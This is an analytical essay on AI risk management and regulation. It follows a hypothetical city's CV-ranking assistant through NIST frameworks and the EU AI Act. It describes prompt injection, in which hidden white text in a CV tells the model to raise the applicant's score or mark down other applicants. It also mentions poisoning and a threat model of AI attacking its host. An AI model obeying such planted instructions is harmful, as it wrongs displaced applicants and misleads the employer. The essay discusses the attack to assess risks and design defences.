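An organisation can estimate the likelihood of familiar risks from past incidents. If the city has lost about four of its 2,000 laptops in each of the past five years, it can expect to lose about four next year. It has no such record for attacks that hide instructions in CVs. Public incident databases don't measure how often these attacks happen, the city may not notice the ones that succeed, and each new version of the model makes old counts less relevant.

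Engineers can give a relay a failure rate because relays fail at random and tests show how long they last. Software fails systematically, so a fault produces the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a paper for the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) argues that machine learning is even harder to assess, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. She calls determining a model's probability of failure an open problem.

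When risk managers can't estimate a risk by counting past incidents, they often ask experts. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists about 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts anonymously give estimates and reasons, read each other's responses, and can then revise their own. Assuming that organisations and governments carry on as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance each of a catastrophic outcome within five years.

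"Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss, and Saeri and colleagues concede that their thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent. They describe the percentages as summaries of belief, and warn that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk above or below the 10% line. A government can use the survey to help decide which risks to study first, but a city can't use it to estimate how many doctored CVs to expect. The city has to start with a guess, state how wrong it might be, and improve it with its own measurements.

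### Choosing a treatment

Risk managers usually choose among four treatments. The city can avoid the risk by returning to the old scoring formula, reduce it with filters and human checks, transfer part of the cost through insurance or a contract, or accept it. The city can often close the risk register entry for an ordinary software flaw after a patch, but the entry for a model flaw usually stays open, so the city must decide how many errors it will tolerate. Monitoring then becomes part of the treatment, in line with NIST's case for continuous monitoring and updating.

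Every treatment for an AI flaw is partial, so organisations have to combine several. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) take this as their main lesson from older fields such as nuclear power, where engineers call it defence in depth. They illustrate it with a 1961 accident in which an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and released two nuclear bombs. One bomb began its detonation process. The fall disengaged one of its four safety mechanisms, the aircraft's break-up defeated two more, and a single low-voltage switch prevented the explosion.

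The case supports adding layers, but it also shows that one event can disable several of them. If the city's supplier builds the ranking model and the filter from the same base model, wording that works against one may well work against the other. A check on what the assistant can do with the calendar doesn't share this weakness, because it doesn't process the CV.

### Deciding who owns a shared risk

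Every entry in a risk register needs an owner with the authority and budget to act on it. The developer of the underlying model can train it to resist hidden instructions. The company that sells the assistant can process each CV separately and filter the text. The city decides what the assistant may do and whether a person checks its choices. None of the three can remove the risk alone, and each can reasonably say that the others should do more.

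Saeri and colleagues define responsibility by three tests: who can address a risk, who should, and whose failure to act lets the harm happen. For a doctored CV, the developer and the supplier are mainly the ones who can address the risk, but the city's failure to act also lets the harm happen if it sends invitations without looking. Across all 24 risks, the panel assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues call this mismatch a form of moral hazard, because the people best placed to reduce the harm are often not the ones who suffer it. The panel judged broad categories of risk and actor, so its answers don't settle how a particular city and supplier should divide the work.

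Contracts can do some of that. ExecutiveGov reports that the NIST workshop identified a need for stronger provisions on incident notification and vendor responsibilities. The city could require its supplier to announce model updates in advance, report known attacks and keep the previous version available. The data centre where the model runs is another party involved. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* describes a NIST draft, SP 800-239, that treats security there as a responsibility shared by the operator, its tenants and the model's owner, although its discussion of specific measures places more of the obligations on the operator.

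### What the main instruments add

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is the broadest of the documents that organisations can use for this work. It has four functions: govern (set policy and assign responsibility), map (describe the system, its context and the people it affects), measure, and manage. It covers harm to people and society as well as to the organisation, so the city could record an unfair ranking as a harm even if nobody attacked the system. Its treatment of social harm is politically contested. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

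NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) is narrower. It sorts its guidance under the outcomes of the general Cybersecurity Framework, whose six functions are govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. An organisation that already uses the framework can therefore add AI to its existing plan. NIST has written similar profiles for manufacturing, finance and telecommunications.

Neither document sets out detailed technical measures. NIST's control overlays are meant to provide these by adapting individual controls from its security catalogue to AI. The project covers five use cases: adapting a generative model, using a predictive model, running a single agent, running several agents, and developing AI.

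EN 304 223, a baseline standard for AI security from the European standards body ETSI, grew out of a UK government code of practice. Its 13 principles cover a system from design to disposal and assign duties by role. A developer that finds a risk it cannot resolve must tell the organisation operating the system, which addresses part of the ownership problem. The guidance on adopting AI agents that CISA and allied agencies issued in spring 2026 brings agents into organisations' existing security programmes instead of proposing a separate discipline for them.

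| Instrument | Main users | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Anyone who builds or uses AI | Voluntary, first published January 2023 |
| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | Organisations that use NIST's Cybersecurity Framework | Preliminary draft, December 2025 |
| NIST control overlays | Organisations that apply NIST's security controls | Concept paper and one outline |
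| ETSI EN 304 223 | Developers, operators and data custodians | European Standard, announced January 2026 |
| Allied guidance on agents | Organisations adopting agents | Published spring 2026 |

The most detailed American documents are the least finished. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) was open for comment as a preliminary draft until 30 January 2026, and NIST planned an initial public draft for later that year. NIST also meant to issue drafts of the first two overlay volumes by the end of June. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed only the 2025 concept paper and a January outline when NIST updated it on 20 October to change "AI" to "SI". NIST expects to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

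Most of these documents are voluntary, but organisations may still have to follow them. According to Mondaq, procurement rules have often incorporated NIST's security publications, including the catalogue that the overlays adapt, which federal contractors must apply in some settings.

### Least privilege, from the general rule to the AI version

Control AC-6 in NIST's catalogue, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, concerns least privilege. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* reproduces the wording, which covers both users and processes acting on their behalf, so the rule already applies to software as well as people.

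In its January outline for predictive AI (models that forecast or classify), NIST (2026) keeps the rule of least privilege and changes only the explanation, which now names AI agents and applies the rule throughout a model's life. NIST suggests that organisations consider giving separate identities to the programs that train, run and monitor a model. Each account should have access only to specific datasets, model files and computing resources, and NIST expects the necessary permissions to change as the model moves from training to use.

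For the recruitment assistant, the city and its supplier might set up these accounts:

- **Training:** can read past applications and write new weights, but can't see current CVs or the calendar. It loses its access when training ends.
- **Scoring:** can read current CVs and write scores, but can't change the weights.
- **Monitoring:** can read scores and logs, but can't change anything.

An instruction hidden in a CV could then reach only the scoring account. It could still produce a false score, but it could not corrupt the model for future applicants.

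One of the outline's two worked examples is a system that screens CVs and predicts which candidates will succeed. The organisation updates the model after interviews and hires, but applicants whom the model rejects never get an interview. The organisation therefore never learns which of them would have done well, so neither the updates nor least privilege can correct the mistaken rejections. The outline touches on such faults in its control on analysing changes, which warns that a small configuration change may introduce bias or drift.

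The outline also recommends parsing inputs for system commands, much as software detects SQL injection. This control suits a predictive model, which reads data fields and doesn't follow written instructions. Applying it to the language model in the city's assistant would repeat the comparison with SQL injection that David C of the NCSC warned against, because an instruction to a language model can be any ordinary sentence. The separate volumes that NIST plans for generative models and agents will need a different control. They can also draw on the attack taxonomy that NIST released as a draft in November, whereas the outline matches its controls to the 2025 edition.

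### Extending the old frameworks or building new ones

The overlays are the clearest example of the view that AI security should extend conventional cybersecurity. The January outline lists nearly 60 controls for possible use, all from the existing catalogue. NIST assumes that an organisation already has a risk management process and the standard controls for a system of moderate importance. A city without these would have to start with conventional cybersecurity. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) likewise refers to the general Cybersecurity Framework throughout.

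This is weaker evidence than it looks, because NIST built the overlay by matching known attacks to controls already in its catalogue, a method that cannot identify controls the catalogue lacks. NIST seems aware of this limitation, since it asked reviewers to suggest missing controls.

In 2023, Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, made the fullest argument for adapting cybersecurity risk management to AI. They took three approaches from cybersecurity. A functional approach lists the activities an organisation must perform and checks whether each is being done. A lifecycle approach assigns safeguards to each stage of a system's development and use. A threat-based approach catalogues attackers' methods and matches defences to them. Ee and colleagues recommended starting with the functional approach because NIST's AI framework already provided much of the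 structure.

Ee and colleagues tested two of these approaches, the functional and the lifecycle, on the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made in July 2023. They found gaps in risk governance, in reviews before release, and in monitoring and incident response afterwards. Cybersecurity teams would recognise all of these gaps, which supports the case for borrowing their methods. But Ee and colleagues did not think the existing material was enough. AI had no equivalent of NIST's catalogue of about 1,000 security controls, and they wanted someone to write one.

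People on the other side of the dispute usually accept the old controls but argue that these controls leave too much out. *AI Security Priorities*, published by Gekker and colleagues in July 2026, says that AI security is "not simply an extension of traditional cybersecurity", because the field now also includes national strategy, policy and the behaviour of autonomous agents. It also states much of the opposing view, advising organisations to build on existing security frameworks and develop new methods only where AI-specific risks demand them.

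Gekker and colleagues began with interviews, then held a workshop where 14 people from industry, government and civil society refined and scored possible priorities. Seven other experts judged how difficult each would be. Importance is the average of the experts' ratings. Cost-effectiveness also accounts for the effort required and how much others are already doing.

| Rank | By importance | By cost-effectiveness |
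|---|---|---|
| 1 | National strategy to deter theft and sabotage | Open hub of security tools and guidance |
| 2 | Sharing of threat and incident information | Specifications for top-tier red-teaming |
| 3 | Permission frameworks for AI agents | Incident response playbooks |
| 4 | Confidential computing | Risk management framework for agents |
| 5 | AI that writes more secure code | Threat models of AI that attacks its own host |

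Most of these priorities already have counterparts in conventional cybersecurity, including information sharing, permissions, red-teaming and response playbooks. The clearest exception is a threat model in which the AI system attacks the computers it runs on. The rankings are therefore more consistent with the advice to adapt conventional cybersecurity than with the claim that the field is new. Only two priorities, information sharing and a risk management framework for agents, appear in the top ten of both lists.

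Small differences in rank mean little, because with 14 people scoring, one person who moves from the bottom of the scale to the top shifts the average by 7% of its range. The declared interests also matter, because Irregular, which could profit from more auditing, helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another contributor co-founded Watertight AI, which makes oversight tools for agents and could benefit from the recommended framework for managing their risks. RAND gave its independent reviewers the full list of interests and asked them to look for any influence on the method or the recommendations. This review is a real safeguard, but companies selling specialised AI security still gain when customers regard it as a separate field.

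### Harm without an attacker

Khlaaf objects to security frameworks for a different reason. Security protects a system from people and conditions around it, while safety protects people and their surroundings from the system. The recruitment model's bias against people who write in a second language doesn't breach any of the three security properties, so a team that relies on a threat model has no reason to measure it.

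She also argues that a system can do what its makers intended and still be unsafe. An assistant that copies the city's past hiring decisions meets its specification but may treat some applicants unfairly. Safety engineers therefore start from hazards, which are conditions that can lead to harm, whatever their cause, and assess each one's severity and likelihood.

To keep the list of hazards manageable, Khlaaf recommends first defining the conditions in which the system is designed to work. Engineers of automated vehicles already do this, because a car that drives safely on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in a storm. Similarly, if the city approved its assistant for planning officers' CVs written in English, it would need a new assessment before using the assistant to choose nurses. For each set of conditions, the assessor considers who uses the system, whom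 it evaluates, which data it reads and which protected characteristics, such as age, disability or language, might matter.

One reply is that threat modelling need not be so narrow. Shostack's question "What can go wrong?" doesn't mention an attacker, and the Threat Modeling Manifesto includes safety and privacy. A team could answer the question with "the model marks down second-language writers". But STRIDE and the three security properties wouldn't prompt anyone to think of that answer, so Khlaaf's criticism applies more to the usual tools than to the basic method. Ee and colleagues also concede that their threat-based approach concerns only adversaries.

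Khlaaf offers a way to join the two fields. An attack is one possible cause of harm, so a safety assessment can include a threat model and use its findings. For the city, the hazard would be that an unqualified candidate gets the interview, and the possible causes would include a hidden instruction, a backdoor and an ordinary error.

Safety engineering doesn't solve the problem of estimating how likely harm is, however. Khlaaf acknowledges that many methods for building confidence in software, such as formal verification, do not carry over to machine-learning models. Still, harm is sometimes easier to measure when there is no attacker. When the supplier compared 1,000 CVs with less fluent copies, nobody was changing their behaviour to defeat the test. The result should therefore predict the model's future behaviour fairly well as long as the model and the mix of applicants stay the same.

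### A risk entry for the recruitment assistant

Suppose the city starts using the assistant to hire for its schools and hospitals too, and now receives 20,000 applications a year. Its risk manager writes the following entry. All the figures are illustrative.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | An instruction hidden in a CV lifts its author into the top ten |
| CVs with hidden instructions | 1 in 1,000, or 20 a year |
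| Share that succeed | 10%, or 2 a year |
| Loss to the city | $500 in wasted staff time for each, or $1,000 a year |
| Possible treatment | Compare the visible text with the extracted text, and have an officer read any CV where they differ |
| Cost and effect | $3,000 a year, preventing 80% of cases |
| Owner | Head of personnel |
| Review | At every model update |

The calculation is 20,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 2 manipulated rankings a year, but the two rates are very uncertain. If between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 CVs contain hidden instructions, and between 1% and 50% of those succeed, the result is between 0.02 and 100 a year. The city can narrow the first range with little effort by running the text comparison on last year's stored CVs, although this would miss instructions in ordinary visible type.

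Replacing the numbers with words such as "rare" or "likely" would hide the uncertainty without reducing it. The label would also depend on whether the probability is given per application or per year. The chance that any one application leads to a manipulated ranking is 1 in 10,000, but the chance of at least one manipulated ranking during the year is about 86%. In Khlaaf's example of a risk rating, "occasional" covers probabilities from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, so the first figure would fall below that range and the second above it.

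Taken at face value, the entry implies that the city should do nothing, because the treatment would save it $800 a year and cost $3,000. But most of the loss falls on the tenth-placed applicants, who lose their interviews to people with manipulated CVs. The city loses little, because it still interviews ten people and may well hire a good one.

Suppose each displaced applicant had a one in ten chance of getting a job worth $20,000 more to them than their alternative. The expected loss is $2,000 each, or $4,000 a year for the two of them, which brings the total loss to $5,000. A treatment that prevents 80% of that loss is worth $4,000. This is more than it costs, so the decision reverses even though the attack and the defence are the same.

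Money is a crude measure of the harm from an unfair rejection, and the law may require the city to protect applicants regardless of the calculation. But listing losses to other people separately would at least show leaders the losses they are accepting on someone else's behalf. The displaced applicants can't ask for this because they don't know they were in tenth place.

The model's bias against second-language writers needs its own entry in the risk register. If 2,000 of the 20,000 applicants write in a second language, and one in fifty of them loses an interview because of the bias, that is 40 people a year, compared with two who lose one because of hidden instructions. A register of threats would omit this harm because no one attacked the system. Even a register of hazards, which would include it, would value it at close to zero if it counted only the city's losses, since the city fills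 its interview slots either way.

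## Security and fundamental rights in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, will soon give cities in the European Union less freedom to leave applicants' losses out of their calculations. It regulates AI systems much as older EU laws regulate lifts and medical devices. A supplier must show that its product meets certain requirements before selling it, and authorities can later order the product off the market. The requirements are unusual because they protect fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, as well as health and safety. One requirement is cybersecurity, so a supplier has to secure its system partly to protect the people it is used to assess.

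The Act is the most developed attempt so far to put security and rights into one legal scheme, but it is largely untried. Its rules for recruitment systems don't apply until December 2027.

### Why the recruitment assistant counts as high-risk

The Act sorts AI systems into tiers, mainly by what people use them for. It bans those in the top tier, which include systems for social scoring and most software that infers workers' emotions. High-risk systems come next, and are legal if suppliers and users meet the requirements. According to the National Law Review, they include AI in products already covered by safety law (Annex I) and stand-alone systems in sensitive areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement (Annex III). The third tier carries transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot. Suppliers of most other systems, such as spam filters,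 have almost no duties under the Act. Separate rules apply to developers of general-purpose models, which others can adapt to many uses.

Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *High-risk AI systems* that a system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk. A city's language model, for example, would not be high-risk if the city used it only to draft press releases. Annex III systems are exempt from the high-risk category if they pose no significant risk, which might cover a tool that only converts CVs to a common format. But the exemption never covers systems that profile people, such as one that scores their suitability for a job. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that the European Commission issued draft guidelines on classification around the time the EU amended the Act in July 2026.

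### Article 9: one process for safety and rights

The Act calls the supplier the "provider" and the city a "deployer". The European Commission's text of *Article 9* requires the provider of a high-risk system to continuously identify, estimate and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Security teams already work through a similar cycle, but usually to protect their own organisation. Under Article 9, losing an interview counts as a harm to the 40 second-language writers affected each year, even though the city fills every interview slot.

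The provider must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has set in advance. Such thresholds suit models because their flaws often appear in only a proportion of cases. After retraining, the recruitment model still marked down 40 of the 1,000 CVs in less fluent English, or 4%. It would pass if the provider had set its threshold at 5% and fail if the provider had chosen 1%. The Act gives no figure for how much unequal treatment is too much. The provider is the first to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it has a commercial interest in deciding that it is.

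Article 9 applies less clearly to deliberate attacks. It covers intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but an applicant who doctors a CV is arguably not using the assistant at all. The appliedAI Institute's *Risk Management System* interprets the article as covering use by a malicious actor. The provider's duty is limited to risks it can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Nobody can eliminate prompt injection, but it meets that test because narrow permissions and separate scoring sessions limit the damage.

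### Article 15: errors and attacks

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity together. High-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and must also withstand outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. The article lists AI-specific attacks: poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidentiality. It doesn't name prompt injection, but a CV containing a hidden instruction to raise the applicant's score is probably an input of the third kind. Permission to upload a CV doesn't include permission to set one's own score, so it seems a weak defence for the applicant.

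In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues identify legal and technical shortcomings in the Act's provisions on robustness and cybersecurity. They note that a model's output can change unexpectedly because of an attacker or because real data differ from the training data. The two causes can be hard to tell apart. One applicant may write "spearheaded" because she has discovered that the model gives it extra points, and another because she likes the word. The model makes the same mistake with both, so the supplier has to correct it without knowing whether an applicant exploited it deliberately.

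Systems that keep learning after sale can also learn from the results of their own mistakes. If the supplier retrains the assistant on the people the city hires, a biased ranking affects the next version's training data. Article 15 requires providers to reduce such feedback loops as far as possible. A doctored CV that leads to a job could enter the same loop as an example of a good application.

The article requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity, which is less than complete protection. A duty to stop every prompt injection would amount to a ban on using language models for hiring. The vague wording makes the law workable, but it leaves a supplier unsure how much protection is enough.

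### Article 14: the person who checks

Providers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the Act's wording, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it for anomalies and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

Awareness of automation bias may not help much. A personnel officer who has to approve 200 rankings in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, and a warning doesn't add any time. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The city also has duties, since Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But neither article sets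 a minimum time per decision.

The supplier's design affects security as well, because an officer can catch an instruction written in white text only if the screen also shows the text the model received.

### Article 27: the city's own assessment

Before first using the assistant, the city must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The European Commission's text of *Article 27* lists what it has to contain, which for the city might include:

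- **The process, and how long and how often the city will use it:** ranking applicants in every hiring round for two years.
- **The people affected:** all applicants, with separate attention to second-language writers, people with disabilities and those returning from childcare.
- **The specific harms:** an unfair low score, an interview lost to a manipulated CV, or a leak of medical details.
- **The human oversight:** who reviews the rankings, and with what power to change them.
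- **The response if harm occurs:** how applicants complain and who rescores them.

The city then notifies the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. It doesn't need the authority's approval.

EU data protection law already requires an impact assessment for risky uses of personal data. The AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment is broader, according to the law firm Freshfields, and extends to rights such as access to justice and good administration. Since the 2026 amendments, an organization that must do both may refer to its data protection assessment or copy the relevant parts into the fundamental rights assessment. This saves work, but an assessor who mainly copies may overlook harms that don't involve personal data.

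Article 27's fundamental rights impact assessment applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and some users of credit and insurance systems. A supermarket chain could use the same hiring assistant as a public body, on the same applicants, without doing the assessment. According to Recital 96, services of a public nature are particularly important to individuals. But an unfair rejection may harm an applicant just as much when the employer is private.

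### Article 55: the model underneath

The supplier probably built the assistant on another company's general-purpose model. If that model poses "systemic risk", its developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The developer must also ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55*). These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an online edition of the Act, defines systemic risk to include large-scale harm to fundamental rights, public health and security.

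The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that number is six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. By that estimate, the largest model in the poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues, with 13 billion weights and 260 billion tokens, took about 2 × 10²² operations, a five-hundredth of the threshold. A supplier that used such a model would have to secure the finished assistant under Article 15, but the model's developer would have no duty under Article 55 to protect the weights.

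The 2026 amendments partly fill this gap. The supplier of a high-risk system and the companies that provide its components must set out in writing what information, technical access and help the supplier needs. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. If the city modifies the assistant so heavily that the city becomes the provider, the original supplier must explain the system's known limitations and failure modes, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use.

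| Article | Supplier | City |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Manages risks throughout the system's life | Reports problems back to the supplier |
| 14 | Builds in the means of oversight | Appoints trained people with authority to intervene |
| 15 | Tests and protects the system, declares its accuracy | Follows the instructions for use |
| 27 | Supplies information about the system | Assesses the effect on applicants' rights before first use |

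### One hidden line, two kinds of failure

Suppose these rules already apply, and an applicant who deserves 58 points gets 97 by adding a line of white text. Whether the supplier broke the law depends on its precautions. It probably breached Article 15 if it never tested for hidden text, but it may have complied if it used several sensible defences and the applicant found a new wording that got past them.

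The applicant who drops to eleventh place has suffered an injustice, but losing to a cheat is not in itself discrimination. EU equality law protects people against worse treatment connected with characteristics such as ethnic origin, disability, religion or age. The attack could directly involve ethnic origin if the hidden line instructed the assistant to mark down foreign-sounding names and the assistant scored several CVs in one session. Lack of intent would not by itself protect the city from liability, because discrimination under EU law doesn't generally require intent.

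A defence against the attack could also discriminate. Documents designed for screen readers often contain text that doesn't appear on the page, such as descriptions of images. A filter that compares the visible text with the extracted text may therefore flag these documents. Suppose 200 of the 20,000 applicants are blind or partially sighted, and the filter flags 30% of their CVs but only 2% of everyone else's. If the city automatically rejects flagged CVs, it turns away 60 of the 200 for a reason closely connected to their disability. Having an officer read the flagged CVs would avoid most of the harm if the officer knows why an honest document may contain hidden text.

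The Act's reporting duties depend more on the harm caused than on whether there was an attack. A provider must report a "serious incident", which includes a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. The filter's rejection of blind applicants would probably qualify even with no attacker involved, while a manipulated ranking that affected no protected group might not.

To find such a pattern, the city needs to know which applicants have a disability, and EU law normally restricts the use of that information. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law usually called the AI Omnibus, lets suppliers and users process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They must first establish that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they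 have corrected the bias. Testing for discrimination therefore adds a very sensitive dataset to the assets the city must protect.

Under the amended Article 77, an equality body investigating the rejections can also request documents through the product regulator, known as the market surveillance authority. The equality body must go through this authority, which must obtain the documents from the supplier or the city if necessary. Engineers' test results can then serve as evidence in a discrimination case.

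### What applies now and what the EU postponed

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The legislators explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, including Article 55 |
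| 2 August 2026 | The Act in general, apart from provisions with their own dates |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III systems, including recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in Annex I products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

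The last date could matter most to the city. If the supplier puts the assistant on the market before December 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design, the city and supplier have until August 2030 to comply. A private employer with an equally old system has no final deadline. This arrangement protects existing investments, but it conflicts somewhat with the case for continuous updating, because a supplier may hesitate to replace a weak model if the replacement counts as a significant change and brings the whole product under the new rules. A routine filter update presumably wouldn't count, but it is less clear whether a retrained model would.

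The Commission's guidance is also late. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists several documents that the Commission has yet to publish. Its guidance on how suppliers should monitor systems after sale is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules start to apply to recruitment systems.

There is little enforcement to learn from so far. National authorities have had powers to penalise banned uses since August 2025, but several countries were slow to set those authorities up. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026. The duties for recruitment systems were postponed, so no one can have breached them yet. Once they apply, suppliers that breach them will risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. Each country decides how far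 it will fine its own public bodies, so the city may face no fine.

### The missing standard and the Cyber Resilience Act

Harmonised standards are supposed to give practical meaning to words like "appropriate". If a supplier follows a standard that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, its product is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. *Risk Management for High-risk AI Systems* (2026), from the German engineering association VDE, describes EN 18228, which turns Article 9 into a structured process. A separate draft, prEN 18282, covers the cybersecurity requirements. The Commission had wanted all the standards by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed that date by a wide margin. Until a listed cybersecurity standard exists, each supplier has to work out for itself what Article 15 requires and later defend that interpretation.

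The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements, from routers to accounting software, and most of it applies from 11 December 2027. A high-risk AI system that meets that Act's essential requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. The Omnibus copied this rule into the AI Act to make it easier to find.

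The rule partly supports the view that AI security is an extension of established practice, since a supplier can satisfy Article 15 through a general law on digital products. But according to the AI Act's recitals, the assessment under that general law should consider data poisoning, adversarial attacks and, where relevant, risks to fundamental rights. The rule also covers only cybersecurity, so the supplier must still address accuracy, human oversight and bias under the AI Act. If the supplier offers the assistant only as a web service, the Cyber Resilience Act may not apply, and the supplier would then have to meet Article 15 directly.

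### Turning rights into measurements

Some critics doubt that a technical process can protect a right. In *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments under the EU AI Act* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2024), lawyers wrote that nobody had yet developed an effective method for getting from a system's technical description to a concrete analysis of fundamental rights.

Reasonable measures of fairness can conflict. Suppose 20% of one group of applicants and 10% of another hold a required certificate. If the city invites half of the certificate holders in each group and nobody else, equally qualified people have an equal chance, but the city invites 10% of the first group and 5% of the second. To equalise these rates, it would have to favour certificate holders from the second group or invite people without certificates. Engineers can calculate both measures, but choosing between them depends on whether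 the job really requires the certificate, which is a question for employers and courts.

Defenders of the Act can answer that a standard doesn't need to define discrimination. It can require the supplier to measure several gaps, explain its choice and keep the results, which would give a rejected applicant better evidence than most have today. Equality law still applies to the outcome. But a court or employer might treat compliance with the standard as proof that the system is fair.

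### Suppliers that assess themselves

For most Annex III systems, including those for recruitment, the provider assesses its own compliance. The Omnibus confirms that within Annex III, notified bodies (independent assessors) currently deal only with biometric systems. The provider that chose the 5% threshold therefore also decides whether its system complies.

Sinozic-Martinez and Jahnel make a broader version of this criticism in *TA for human security*, where they argue that cybersecurity protects human rights poorly because private companies supply both the infrastructure and the means of protecting it. Their article is mainly theoretical and predates any experience with the Act, but the concern fits a scheme in which the seller writes the risk assessment.

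Self-assessment is normal in EU product law, however, and authorities can demand the documents afterwards. Independent assessors would also need agreed tests, which hardly exist for AI security, and their certificates might be out of date after the next model update. These are good reasons not to require outside assessment immediately, but weaker reasons for never requiring it. Self-assessment works best when faults become obvious, as when a toaster catches fire, and a rejected job applicant rarely learns that a model misread her CV.

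### Military and national security uses

The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An intelligence service could therefore use an AI assistant to choose its officers without meeting the Act's requirements, if it used that version of the assistant only for national security. *Fortifying Digital Europe* (Lingevičius, 2025) surveys research showing that civilian and military uses of technology are increasingly entangled in EU policy, which makes it hard to draw the boundary between excluded and regulated systems.

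The legal justification for excluding military and national security uses is that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and international humanitarian law already governs warfare. The exclusion also ends when someone uses a military system for civilian purposes. Even so, the Act leaves out some of the uses in which an error or a successful attack could do the most harm, and national courts and parliaments vary in how closely they supervise those uses.

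### American state laws on frontier developers

Several US states also regulate the developers of the most powerful models, but their laws concentrate on catastrophic risk and security. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they assess catastrophic risk and how they protect unreleased model weights. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois SB 315 have the same focus.

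None of these laws would help the 40 second-language writers, because their lost interviews fall far below any such threshold. American applicants have to rely on other statutes, such as the Illinois Human Rights Act, which the state separately amended to cover discrimination by AI in hiring. Keeping security and rights in separate laws avoids having to write one standard for both, but a filter that blocks both attackers and blind applicants could pass a security review without anyone having to check whom it rejects.

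## Combining risk management with ethical regulation

Some critics want to close the gap that separate laws leave between security and discrimination by joining risk management to ethical regulation, which means rules, binding or voluntary, that hold a system to protected values such as privacy, non-discrimination and human oversight. Their argument has three steps:

1. An attack on an AI system can succeed by making the system treat people wrongly.
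2. An organisation that counts only its own losses will miss that harm.
3. The people who run its security should therefore answer to those the system affects, as well as to their employer.

### Testing the argument

The doctored CV shows that an attack can work by making a system treat people wrongly. Attacks on older software could do this too. A clerk who falsifies a credit record, for example, can make a bank reject a creditworthy customer. But many attacks on AI don't make the system mistreat anyone. Someone who copies a developer's model weights harms the developer, and harms other people only by misusing the copy later.

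The claim about loss estimates holds for the city, whose risk entry was $1,000 a year when it counted only wasted staff time and $5,000 when it included the displaced applicants. A legislature could close that gap without appealing to ethics by making the city compensate the people it wrongs, much as it can make polluters pay for the damage they cause. But displaced applicants rarely find out that they were wronged. If only one in 50 did, a court would have to award each applicant who found out $100,000 for an expected loss of $2,000 to make the city bear the full cost of its errors.

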